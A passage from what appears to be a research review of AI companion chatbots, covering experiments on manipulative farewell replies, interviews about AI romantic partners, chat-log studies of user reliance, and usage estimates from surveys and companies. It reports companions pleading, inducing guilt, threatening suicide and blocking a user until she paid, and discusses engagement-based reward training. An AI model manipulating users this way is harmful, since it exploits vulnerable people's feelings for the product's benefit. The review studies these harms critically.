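Participants' ratings afterwards suggest that curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. For all five manipulative replies, angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, probably because they wrote short rebukes and left. Guilt explained none of the effects, which is unsurprising because participants had known the chatbot for only about fifteen minutes.

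The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, so much of the extra engagement was people still trying to end the conversation. About 43% were polite about it. One person, whom the chatbot Jessie had grabbed by the arm in role-play, offered to come back after eight that evening. Others asked whether the chatbot was threatening them.

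The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure, because the neutral reply closes the conversation while each of the others leaves something open. People tend to answer a question or ask what the "one more thing" is. A harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might have kept some users talking too, but the experiment didn't test one.

The hint works even without a bond between the user and the companion. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it kept people chatting just as long after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. It made them more curious but didn't make them expect more fun from continuing. Pleas and guilt might well work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but none of these experiments tested that. De Freitas (2026), in the summary of a talk with the same title as the paper,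 adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the chat when they sense a manipulative intent.

Clingy replies carry a commercial risk. The plea and the grip on the arm made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. So the reply that kept people talking longest also seemed to pose the least risk to the company. These were reactions to an imaginary app, but some real reactions were similar. After the main experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called theirs "clingy" and "possessive". One said it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if they left.

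### Romantic partners that won't let go

At least one companion has made the same threat. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Ten used companion apps, and the other six used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

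Chen and Hiniker sort the companions' behavior into three groups, the first of which they call "manufacturing intimacy". In this group, the companion speeds up the relationship, agrees with the user about everything, or insists that it is real. One chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When the user asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and they became a couple.

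"Fostering co-dependency" covers companions that ask for care, promise to always be there, and keep the conversation going with questions. A student told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he began to reassure it.

The last group, "violating relational boundaries", includes jealousy, unwanted sexual talk, staged quarrels and a suicide threat. When a woman wanted to break up with a Character.AI companion that had insulted her and told her what to wear, it said it would kill itself if she left.

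Some of these categories are broad. Chen and Hiniker count follow-up questions as coaxing, although ordinary assistants ask them too, and they count "I'm here to listen" as fostering co-dependency. One woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people. It replied that this might be good for her and that until then she would always have it, which a friend could also say out of kindness. The participants also chose which excerpts to share, so the study shows what kinds of reply occur but not how often.

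Chen and Hiniker call all of these tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already used the term in a workshop paper. The concept extends the older idea of dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users. Some relationship-based patterns predate today's chatbots, such as a dialog box that makes people feel they are letting someone down by declining an offer.

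In the clearest case from the interviews, a woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they quarrelled, and she had to win it back. This soon used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. The suicide threat fits the definition less well. It frightened the woman who received it so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship, which can't have been in the company's interest.

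### Designed, learned or imitated?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users. But they studied conversations, which don't show whether a clingy reply came from a company's instructions, training that rewarded long chats, or fiction in the model's training data. De Freitas and colleagues also leave this question open.

There is some direct evidence that developers design chatbots to keep users talking. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that the website of Grok, xAI's chatbot, exposed the hidden prompts for several of its personas. One prompt, for a conspiracy theorist rather than a romantic persona, tells the model to keep the human engaged by asking follow-up questions. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that xAI's instructions describe Ani, its romantic companion, as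 "codependent". Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok's companions also come with push notifications, relationship levels, and "streaks" that unlock special clothing, all features that developers have to add deliberately.

Training could produce the same behaviour without anyone planning it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai chose its replies at the time. The chatbot drafted several, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most engaging. In the simplest version, the reward model learned from past chats in which a reply counted as engaging only if the user wrote back.

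Under that rule, a gracious goodbye always counts as a failure because the user leaves, while "Wait, one more thing" counts as a success whenever the user asks what the thing is. A reward model trained this way could easily come to favour manipulative farewells, even if nobody at the company had thought about farewells. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Yet in the later audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Chai may have changed its models by then, but the result gives little support to the idea that rewarding long chats is enough to make a companion app manipulate users who try to leave.

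Meta has used similar signals for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main reward in training came from human raters' choices of the more engaging reply. The team also selected some training examples by predicting whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between mid-2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. Both witty and guilt-inducing replies can increase engagement, so these gains alone don't show that the characters learned to pressure users to stay.

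Irvine and colleagues tuned their chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. In many novels, lovers beg each other to stay. Imitating fiction explains the suicide threat well, since another user had based the character that made it on a possessive man in a book. The woman who fell for the character hadn't read the book. The grip on the arm also reads like a line from a story, with the action set off from the speech.

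The mix of tactics in the audit is another reason to doubt that companies had carefully tuned these farewells. Careful tuning would probably have produced many hints that the app had one more thing to share, since those hints kept people talking longest and annoyed them least. But the audited apps claimed to be hurt more often than they used such hints. Long-standing users may respond differently from Jessie's visitors, though, and a company could also tune its product badly.

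Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, accept that such patterns can emerge from a model without intent to deceive, but argue that the differences between platforms point to design choices. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. But Flourish and PolyBuzz differ in their prompts, their characters and possibly their models, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these matters.

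Finding the cause would require changing one thing at a time. Liao and colleagues did this in part. They gave every model the same characters, so the large differences in harm must have come from the models. A similar test limited to goodbyes would be more useful here. Researchers could then remove the hidden prompt and, separately, compare the same model before and after engagement training. If a model without that training produces clingy goodbyes only when it plays a clingy character, imitation is the likelier explanation.

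Outsiders can run the last of these tests on open models, but only the companies can run the others on their own products. The companies also hold the best evidence of intent, which is what they knew when they chose a version. If a company finds in a trial that guilt-inducing messages lengthen sessions and releases that version anyway, it has made a design decision, even if no employee wrote the messages.

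### The users' side

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, asked how these relationships affected people's lives. The participant tables in their two papers match in age, platform and length of relationship, so these are the same 16 people. The second paper therefore can't confirm the first, but it shows how the users judged their relationships.

Most users thought the overall effect was good. An autistic man used his companions to get through meltdowns between therapy sessions, and was usually ready to rejoin his family after about 20 minutes. A woman with depression and anxiety took her medication more regularly. Another woman called her relationship a "trial run" and said it had given her the confidence to make friends at college. Some of the reported benefits are harder to assess. One man gave up his medication and his therapy because he felt so much less anxious,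 and he counted this as a success.

The same person often described both benefits and harms. The woman whose companion threatened suicide said it had eased her worries and taught her to avoid possessive men, but she had also skipped classes to talk to it. Another woman had to swear her love repeatedly to a companion that said it did not believe her. She credited it with teaching her what love is, and compared how hard it was to do without it to taking drugs. Four of the 16 wondered whether the relationship could continue outside the app, or firmly believed it could, in some cases after death.

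Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online communities devoted to AI companions, and ten participants were still in their relationships, so they had some reason to think well of those relationships.

Seven participants had broken up with a companion, and five went back. Those who explained why mostly said they were lonely or had nobody to tell about their day. One also missed how his companions waved and moved their faces as they talked. None of them mentioned a plea to stay, although people may not notice everything that influences them.

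Users sometimes pursued the chatbot, too. One woman declared her love to DeepSeek for three or four days while it kept telling her to love someone in the real world. She said the refusals hurt, and it eventually agreed to be with her. Another woman, angry with her companion, said she was going to bed and wished it goodnight. It replied "Goodnight", which would have passed the farewell audit but upset her even more.

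## What do the chat logs of companion users show?

Most people in the goodbye experiments had been talking to their chatbot for about 15 minutes. Nguyen and colleagues closely read donated chat logs to learn what people say to a companion they already have. They found signs of reliance in most conversations, but in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages. They rarely found signs of dependence in the strict sense, such as prioritizing the chatbot over all other company or returning after trying to quit.

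### Most conversations, few messages

The logs that Nguyen and colleagues read came from *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to share their chats. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 37 people who had sent only screenshots and all transcripts that were purely role-play. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people, with 12,726 user messages.

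The coders found at least one of their 14 reliance behaviours in 72 transcripts (63.2%) but in only 1,243 messages (9.8%). The share of transcripts is higher because a single message is enough for a whole transcript to count. If someone sends 200 messages and tells the chatbot once that it is a real friend, the transcript counts even if the other 199 messages show no reliance.

The marked messages were also very unevenly spread. Five transcripts had 294, 240, 89, 81 and 51 of them, or 60.7% of the total. The other 67 transcripts with any marked messages averaged about seven each, and the median for all 72 was four. A description of companion users based on the pooled messages would therefore mostly reflect no more than five people.

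Another reason the 9.8% is a poor guide to a typical conversation is that long transcripts, which contained a lot of ordinary talk, dominate a pooled percentage. In the median transcript with any of these behaviours, a quarter of the user's messages showed one. The median number of such messages was only four, so many of these conversations must have been short.

The coders found harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). They counted unhappiness as harm only if the chatbot, or the user's relationship with it, had caused or worsened it, so a user who only told the chatbot about a miserable job would not count. By this measure, most transcripts that showed reliance contained no visible harm, but people may not tell a chatbot about lost sleep or a neglected friend.

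### Common and rare behaviours

The table shows how often each behaviour occurred. The last column shows how well the best automatic detector found it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What the user does | Messages | Transcripts (of 114) | Best detector score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the chatbot as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Shares their private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
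| Turns to it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge their feelings or decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Shows a mood that the chatbot set off | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Gets upset when it breaks character | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Feels hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Says that no person compares with it | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Says they need other people less | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says it makes them less lonely | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
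| Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Keeps returning after trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In half of all transcripts, the user treated the chatbot as a real companion. Sharing one's private life accounted for more messages, because a story about one's family usually takes several messages to tell. Neither behaviour amounts to dependence. Nguyen and colleagues call their code for seeking comfort "emotional dependence to AI", which is easy to misread. The code applies even when a user says that talking to the chatbot brought some relief, which is ordinary emotional reliance.

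Four behaviours come closer to dependence as defined earlier: letting the chatbot judge one's feelings or decisions, placing it above people, needing others less, and returning after trying to stop. At most 24 transcripts (21%) contain any of these, and even that count is generous, because asking the chatbot whether one is overthinking a worry can count as letting it judge. The 63.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many companion users are dependent.

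Some behaviours were rare among users but frequent in the chats where they appeared. Fear of losing the chatbot appeared 27 times, all in two transcripts. One user told their companion, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore."

### What went along with harm

The 12 transcripts that showed harm contained 117 instances of it, including 37 of negative emotions, 19 of dependency, 14 of anger and 9 of distress. In several cases the user was upset because the chatbot had been a poor companion. One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. Another user said a chatbot partner had kept them alive, felt guilty for not visiting it more often, and complained that it no longer sent flowers and poems.

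Nguyen and colleagues counted how often harm occurred together with each of the five most common behaviours. Letting the chatbot judge had the highest rate, with 23 pairings per 100 messages showing that behaviour, followed by seeking comfort (14), trusting its advice (10), treating it as a companion (6) and sharing one's private life (4). Treating the chatbot as a companion had the most pairings in total (27), followed by sharing one's private life (26), seeking comfort (25), trusting its advice (21) and letting it judge (20), but a more common behaviour has more chances to coincide with harm.

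Handing over one's judgement seems more closely tied to harm than seeing the chatbot as a friend is, which fits the team's decision to define overreliance partly by lost autonomy. Part of the link is true by definition, though, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so a user who relies on the chatbot for guidance can receive a reliance label and a harm label for much the same thing. Without the dependency pairings, letting the chatbot judge still has about 16 harm pairings per 100 messages, compared with 3 to 8 for each of the other four behaviours. But this pattern rests on a dozen people, several of whom appear under almost every behaviour.

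Some of the cases counted as harm are also debatable. The team's examples of dependency include a man who found the chatbot's advice useful and planned to come back for more. A woman felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests. When a chatbot encouraged another woman to see a therapist, she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A human friend could have prompted any of these reactions. The coders' median agreement was similar for harms (0.78) and reliance behaviours (0.73), but this shows only that they applied the definitions in the same way.

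*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot replies to vulnerable users in logs from the same donation project and in a four-week study of 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1. Replika tended to ask questions and offer warmth, while GPT-4.1 gave advice. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was an estimated 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical help. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions and more often set boundaries or referred them to outside help. The users and settings also differed, so the products alone may not explain the gap.

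### Can software find these behaviours?

Careful human coding is too slow for a company with millions of users, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, run locally to keep the chats private. For each behaviour, a model received a definition and one message, with up to five messages on either side for context, and answered yes or no to whether the message showed the behaviour. In some versions, it also received seven worked examples from other users.

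The score in the table, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At least one detector met the team's standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70, for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The detectors missed every case of the other two, which were needing other people less and returning after trying to stop. Both are among the most direct signs of dependence.

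The successful scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work on ordinary chats. One in five test messages showed the behaviour, a ratio the team chose so that they could compare rare and common behaviours fairly. Most behaviours are far rarer in the actual logs.

The detector for users treating the chatbot as a companion found 79% of the real cases, and 63% of its flags were correct. In a test of 1,000 messages, 200 would show the behaviour. The detector would catch 158 of them and wrongly flag 94 of the other 800. In 1,000 messages from the logs, only about 36 show the behaviour. The detector would catch 28 of those, but if it wrongly flagged the same share of the other 964, it would raise 114 false alarms, and only one flag in five would be correct.

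That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The team made half of the negative examples difficult by choosing messages that showed a different reliance behaviour. Such messages make up only about 6% of the logs, and ordinary small talk should cause fewer false alarms. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of error, so we can't calculate how many fewer.

Luck probably raised the scores too, because the team tried 24 versions of each detector and reported the best one's score on the same messages they used to choose it. The perfect score for easing loneliness is based on at most seven messages from four transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the scores as estimates of how well the detectors would work in real use, and say that a false alarm could interrupt a relationship the user finds supportive.

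### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Nguyen and colleagues could follow individual conversations closely, but had too few people to compare groups of users. Zhang and colleagues studied more people in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the final version of which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Of the 1,131 users they surveyed, 237 donated a total of 4,664 sessions of about 100 messages each. One language model summarised each session in at most two sentences, and another sorted the summaries into productivity, entertainment, curiosity and companionship. Human checkers agreed with about 93% of these classifications.

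People who call a chatbot their friend but don't name companionship as their main purpose may be describing both accurately. Someone can open Character.AI for fun and still call a favourite character a friend. The researchers also classified descriptions broadly, counting "my virtual dog named after my real dog" as a companion. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that more than 80% of donated sessions revolved around emotional and social support. But it uses an older count of donors, 244, so this share may also be out of date.

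Zhang and colleagues measured well-being as the average of six answers on a seven-point scale. All three of their measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being. The last two columns of the table show whether the link was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensely or were more willing to confide in them.

| Measure of companionship | Link with well-being | Extra link with intense use | Extra link with self-disclosure |
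| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose, chosen from a list | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| User's own description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | no estimate |

People who named companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower than others who used chatbots equally intensely, roughly the same as the gap between single people and people with partners in the same analysis. The finding that intense use and self-disclosure strengthen the link between companionship use and lower scores is less certain, because it holds on only one measure of companionship.

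Part of the link comes from how well-being is scored. Three of the score's six statements concern loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging in one's community. If a woman seeks out a chatbot because she has just moved to a town where she knows nobody, she will score low on all three, even when the chatbot does her no harm.

More intense use, however, went with higher well-being in the survey (0.27), though not among those who donated logs. Only one of the seven questions used to measure intensity is about hours. Others are about whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, which is closer to attachment. People who are proud of a hobby are often fairly content, so the result is little evidence that spending longer with a chatbot makes anyone happier.

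People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found that this use was not linked to better outcomes for these people than for others, which suggests that chatbots did not make up for missing friends. The estimated difference (0.07) was close enough to zero to rule out a difference of the size they had decided in advance would matter.

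They also found that having many confidants went with a smaller gain in well-being among intense users than among other users, and they suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human company. But the same result means that the link between intense use and higher well-being was strongest among people with few confidants. It was about 0.36 for someone with a fairly small circle and 0.14 for someone with a fairly large one. Stanford HAI reports that intense use among people with small circles went with poor well-being, which doesn't match the published analysis.

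### Whose feelings are in a role-play?

Nguyen and colleagues left out about a quarter of their transcripts as pure role-play, since a character's words need not be the user's feelings.

Chats on Character.AI in particular call for cautious interpretation. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,468 of the descriptions that users write to create characters there, including those of the most popular ones. Many resembled the plots of romantic fiction, and a substantial number of the intimate ones involved violence or placed the user under the power of a dominant man. Someone who pleads with such a character may just be keeping to the genre. But the researchers studied descriptions and forum posts, so their findings don't show what people went on to say in the chats.

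Removing whole transcripts also leaves a lot of fiction in the data. One of the 12 transcripts with harm centres on a fictional breakup with an ex-partner. As an example of users treating the AI as a real companion, Nguyen and colleagues describe someone asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Their rules exclude clearly bounded role-play, but this user could have been playing along. Treating the chatbot as a companion is the most widespread of the 14 behaviours, so classifying a few cases like this differently could noticeably change the 63.2%.

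Zhang and colleagues kept role-play chats in their data, where they are sometimes hard to recognise. To protect privacy, they instructed the summarising model to leave out names, including the chatbot's, which is the best clue that a user was talking to a fictional character. One summary, filed under emotional and social support, describes a user asking "a wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on their legacy in an ongoing conflict. The user sounds much more like a fantasy hero consulting a mentor than a person in need of help. Another summary, filed under dark role-play, describes a user discussing their own experience of making high-purity meth, which may be partly drawn from *Breaking Bad*.

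The same problem affects the measure of self-disclosure. The researchers told a model to look for the user's own experiences and to ignore sarcasm and passing moods, but their list of exclusions doesn't include lines spoken in character. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Some of these conversations may describe a character's feelings rather than the user's, though surely not all of them do.

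Role-play still matters, because people put their own lives into it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes a 17-year-old who built a middle-school story from memory to relive that time. Others had "comfort characters" from books and cartoons, or made a therapist character for a specific problem, such as moving house. Players of live-action role-playing games call it "bleed" when a character's feelings spill over into their own. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) applies the term to chatbots, and notes that these games have safety routines for bleed, while chatbots have no settled conventions for separating fiction from reality.

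People can also become dependent on the fiction itself. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that counts escapist role-play as one of three types of chatbot addiction. A man who plays a starship captain for six hours every night might be unable to stop, yet never tell the chatbot anything about himself. His messages would reveal almost nothing about his dependence, so researchers would need to know how long he plays and whether he has tried to cut down. They could also ask donors to mark the passages they wrote in character, since donors may not always be sure but know more than a coder does.

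### Who donates their chats

About 55% of the people in Hwang and colleagues' survey agreed to donate their chats. Nguyen and colleagues found that donors with usable logs resembled the full survey group demographically, but people of the same age and sex can differ in how attached they are to a chatbot.

Only 21% of Zhang and colleagues' participants donated their chat logs, for a $20 bonus. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares donors with the other participants. Donors had used Character.AI for longer, were more willing to confide in chatbots, and had lower well-being, but they used chatbots less intensely. (Zhang and colleagues write that donors used them more intensely, but their table shows the opposite.) Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating. The logs therefore probably overrepresent confessions and unhappiness, and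 underrepresent the most intense users.

Donors could also choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive parts. Someone might easily share lighthearted role-play but withhold a conversation in which they begged a chatbot not to leave.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model to correct for differences between people who donated their chat logs and people who didn't. The model estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to adjust the link between companionship and well-being. But they estimated that chance only from age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, leaving out willingness to confide and intensity of use, two of the strongest predictors of donation. The method also works best with a factor that affects whether people donate but not their well-being, such as a randomly varied payment for donating. Their model had no such factor, so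 the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions.

Company-wide logs avoid donation bias because they include people who would never volunteer their chats. Percentages from donated logs describe only the donors, so these logs are most useful for showing which kinds of behaviour occur and which occur together.

### Which came first

Diyi Yang, whose lab ran Zhang and colleagues' survey, told Stanford HAI that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. A single survey can't establish that AI makes people lonelier, since lonely people may be the ones who seek out chatbots.

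Some users do describe the chatbot as the cause. In the survey, one person wrote that they no longer talked to their husband. Another reported avoiding responsibilities to spend all their free time with characters, and obsessively refreshing the page whenever the site went down. Others wrote that characters calmed their panic attacks better than people did, or let them practice talking to others. These accounts make both harm and benefit plausible, but people often misjudge what has made them unhappy.

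Better evidence comes from *Living with AI Companions*, which followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Because the companionship came first, it is harder to attribute the whole link to users already being unhappy. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and people who had stopped using the app or were doing badly may have been less likely to reply.

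Loneliness and chatbot use may well each increase the other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which lonely people turned to chatbots for company and such use was followed by more loneliness, though the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Randomised trials can directly test the chatbot's effect. Long, dated chat histories could help show whether people turn to a companion more after a bad month, but few donors have supplied them so far. Only 63 of Nguyen and colleagues' participants had usable timestamps, and many of those histories were very short.

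## How common are signs of dependence on general-purpose assistants?

OpenAI and Anthropic can use software to analyze millions of ChatGPT and Claude conversations, whereas donated logs from companion apps cover a few hundred volunteers. In published estimates, OpenAI found signs of strong emotional attachment in well under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and Anthropic found them in well under 1% of Claude conversations. Surveys produce much higher figures, mostly because they count anyone who turns to a chatbot for company or comfort.

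### What the surveys count

Two large surveys of young people, both reported in November 2026, gave very different figures. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% said they used chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*).

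Both results can be true, because a 16-year-old who talks to ChatGPT most nights about a breakup might call it a companion without thinking of it as mental health support. Gallup also surveyed people in their early twenties and included countries such as Brazil, where young people use AI far more than in Britain.

Estimates depend on which use people are asked about, even when the respondents are the same. In Gallup's survey, 68% had asked AI for advice, about twice as many as had used it as a companion. The word "companion" also covers relationships of different depth. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles who had one.

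Surveys of adults also differ in whom they count. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Almost half of users in severe distress had done so. The shares among all adults must be lower, because these figures cover only AI users.

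Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts emotional or social use at 27% of American adults who use the internet. The Korean journalist Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), describes these users as people who bring personal, emotional or social questions to a chatbot. That could include someone who asks how to word a birthday card to an estranged brother. Half of these users, or roughly one in seven online adults, said that talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, which is closer to emotional reliance.

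Some figures combine largely unrelated uses. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support, which could include many who use them only for schoolwork.

None of these figures measures dependence, and most would include a nurse who tells a chatbot about a bad shift. In the English survey, nearly all the students who used chatbots for mental health support also got help from friends, family or professionals, which is some evidence against exclusive reliance. About two thirds still wanted more support, so some may have turned to chatbots because they didn't have enough other support, rather than to avoid people.

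### The first large log study

According to The New York Times, OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in late 2024, when its safety researchers teamed up with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The resulting paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, covers more than 3 million conversations.

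To protect users' privacy, a language model checked these conversations for 25 emotional cues, and nobody read them. Five broad classifiers tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem problems and potential dependence. Another 20 covered specific signs, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". The software ran a specific classifier only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation, and otherwise recorded a "no". This saved a lot of computing, but if the broad classifiers missed an emotional conversation, the specific signs in it went uncounted.

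The classifier for potential dependence was broad. It flagged conversations "hinting at dependence on the model for emotional validation or support", which might well include the nurse's conversation.

The people in the study were also atypical ChatGPT users. The researchers selected only users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. Some were a random sample of voice users, and the rest were "power users" who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones, so rates from voice users would overstate emotional use in typed chats.

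Emotional use was spread unevenly across users. Phang and colleagues took about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English and calculated the share of each person's conversations that each classifier flagged. For most classifiers, most people had almost no flagged conversations, often fewer than 1%. Flags were regular only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they covered more than half of all conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for loneliness.

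Most of these heavy users rarely said anything the classifiers counted as emotional, so heavy use was a poor sign of attachment here too. But power users had more flagged conversations than the random sample, more than twice as many for some cues.

Among power users with at least 14 days of use, the researchers found that the share of flagged conversations mostly stayed level or fell over time, though it rose for a small group. They can't tell from the logs whether a growing bond with the assistant or something else in these people's lives caused the rise.

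To check the classifiers against users' own views, the team ran a short survey, which got 4,076 replies. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare answers with logs, and those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affection and sought more support in their conversations. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real about how people see the chatbot, but it doesn't test whether they can detect dependence. The survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who never used the website, possibly including some voice users, since voice mode was at first available only on phones.

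### OpenAI's weekly estimate

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment".

The guidelines behind this estimate are stricter than the phrase suggests. They separate healthy engagement from concerning use, such as an exclusive attachment that harms relationships or well-being or interferes with obligations. This is fairly close to this report's definition of emotional dependence, so the estimate shouldn't include the bus driver with his evening chats.

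If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, the two percentages imply that roughly one in five of their messages showed signs of attachment. They probably sent more than average, in which case the share would be lower.

The estimate also covers only a single week. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week. OpenAI did not report how many people showed signs in more than one week, so the figure can't distinguish lasting dependence from a bad week after a breakup.

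### What a small error rate does to the estimate

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to 1.2 million people, as Platformer calculated. That estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy. As with the detectors tested on donated logs, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare, which OpenAI acknowledges.

Suppose that a share p of users are really attached in OpenAI's sense. The classifier finds a share s of them, and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. Then:

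share of users flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

OpenAI did not publish s or f, or say whether it had corrected its estimate for errors. The table uses invented error rates to show how many people would really be attached if the classifier flagged 1.2 million out of 800 million.

| Attached users found (s) | Other users wrongly flagged (f) | Users really attached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 1.2 million |
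| 50% | 0.01% | 2.2 million |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.5 million |
| Any | 0.15% | 0 |

The published estimate could be too high or too low. In the third row, the classifier is right about 99.9% of the people who aren't attached, but there are nearly 800 million of them, so it wrongly flags about 800,000, or two thirds of the 1.2 million people flagged. In the second row, it makes fewer false alarms but misses half of the real cases, so the published number is too low.

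Errors can also add up over a week. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flagged message is enough to count the user as attached. About 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week would be counted by mistake, and about 1% of those who send 1,000. Someone who uses the assistant all day for translation would therefore be far more likely to be miscounted than an occasional user. OpenAI hasn't explained how it gets from flagged messages to flagged users, so it is unclear how much this affects the 0.15% figure.

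### Attachment and reliance on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) describes an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It counted 2.9% as affective, meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

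These figures are low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, and partly because the researchers left out requests to write stories and counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. Some conversations that began as coaching or counselling turned into companionship as they grew longer.

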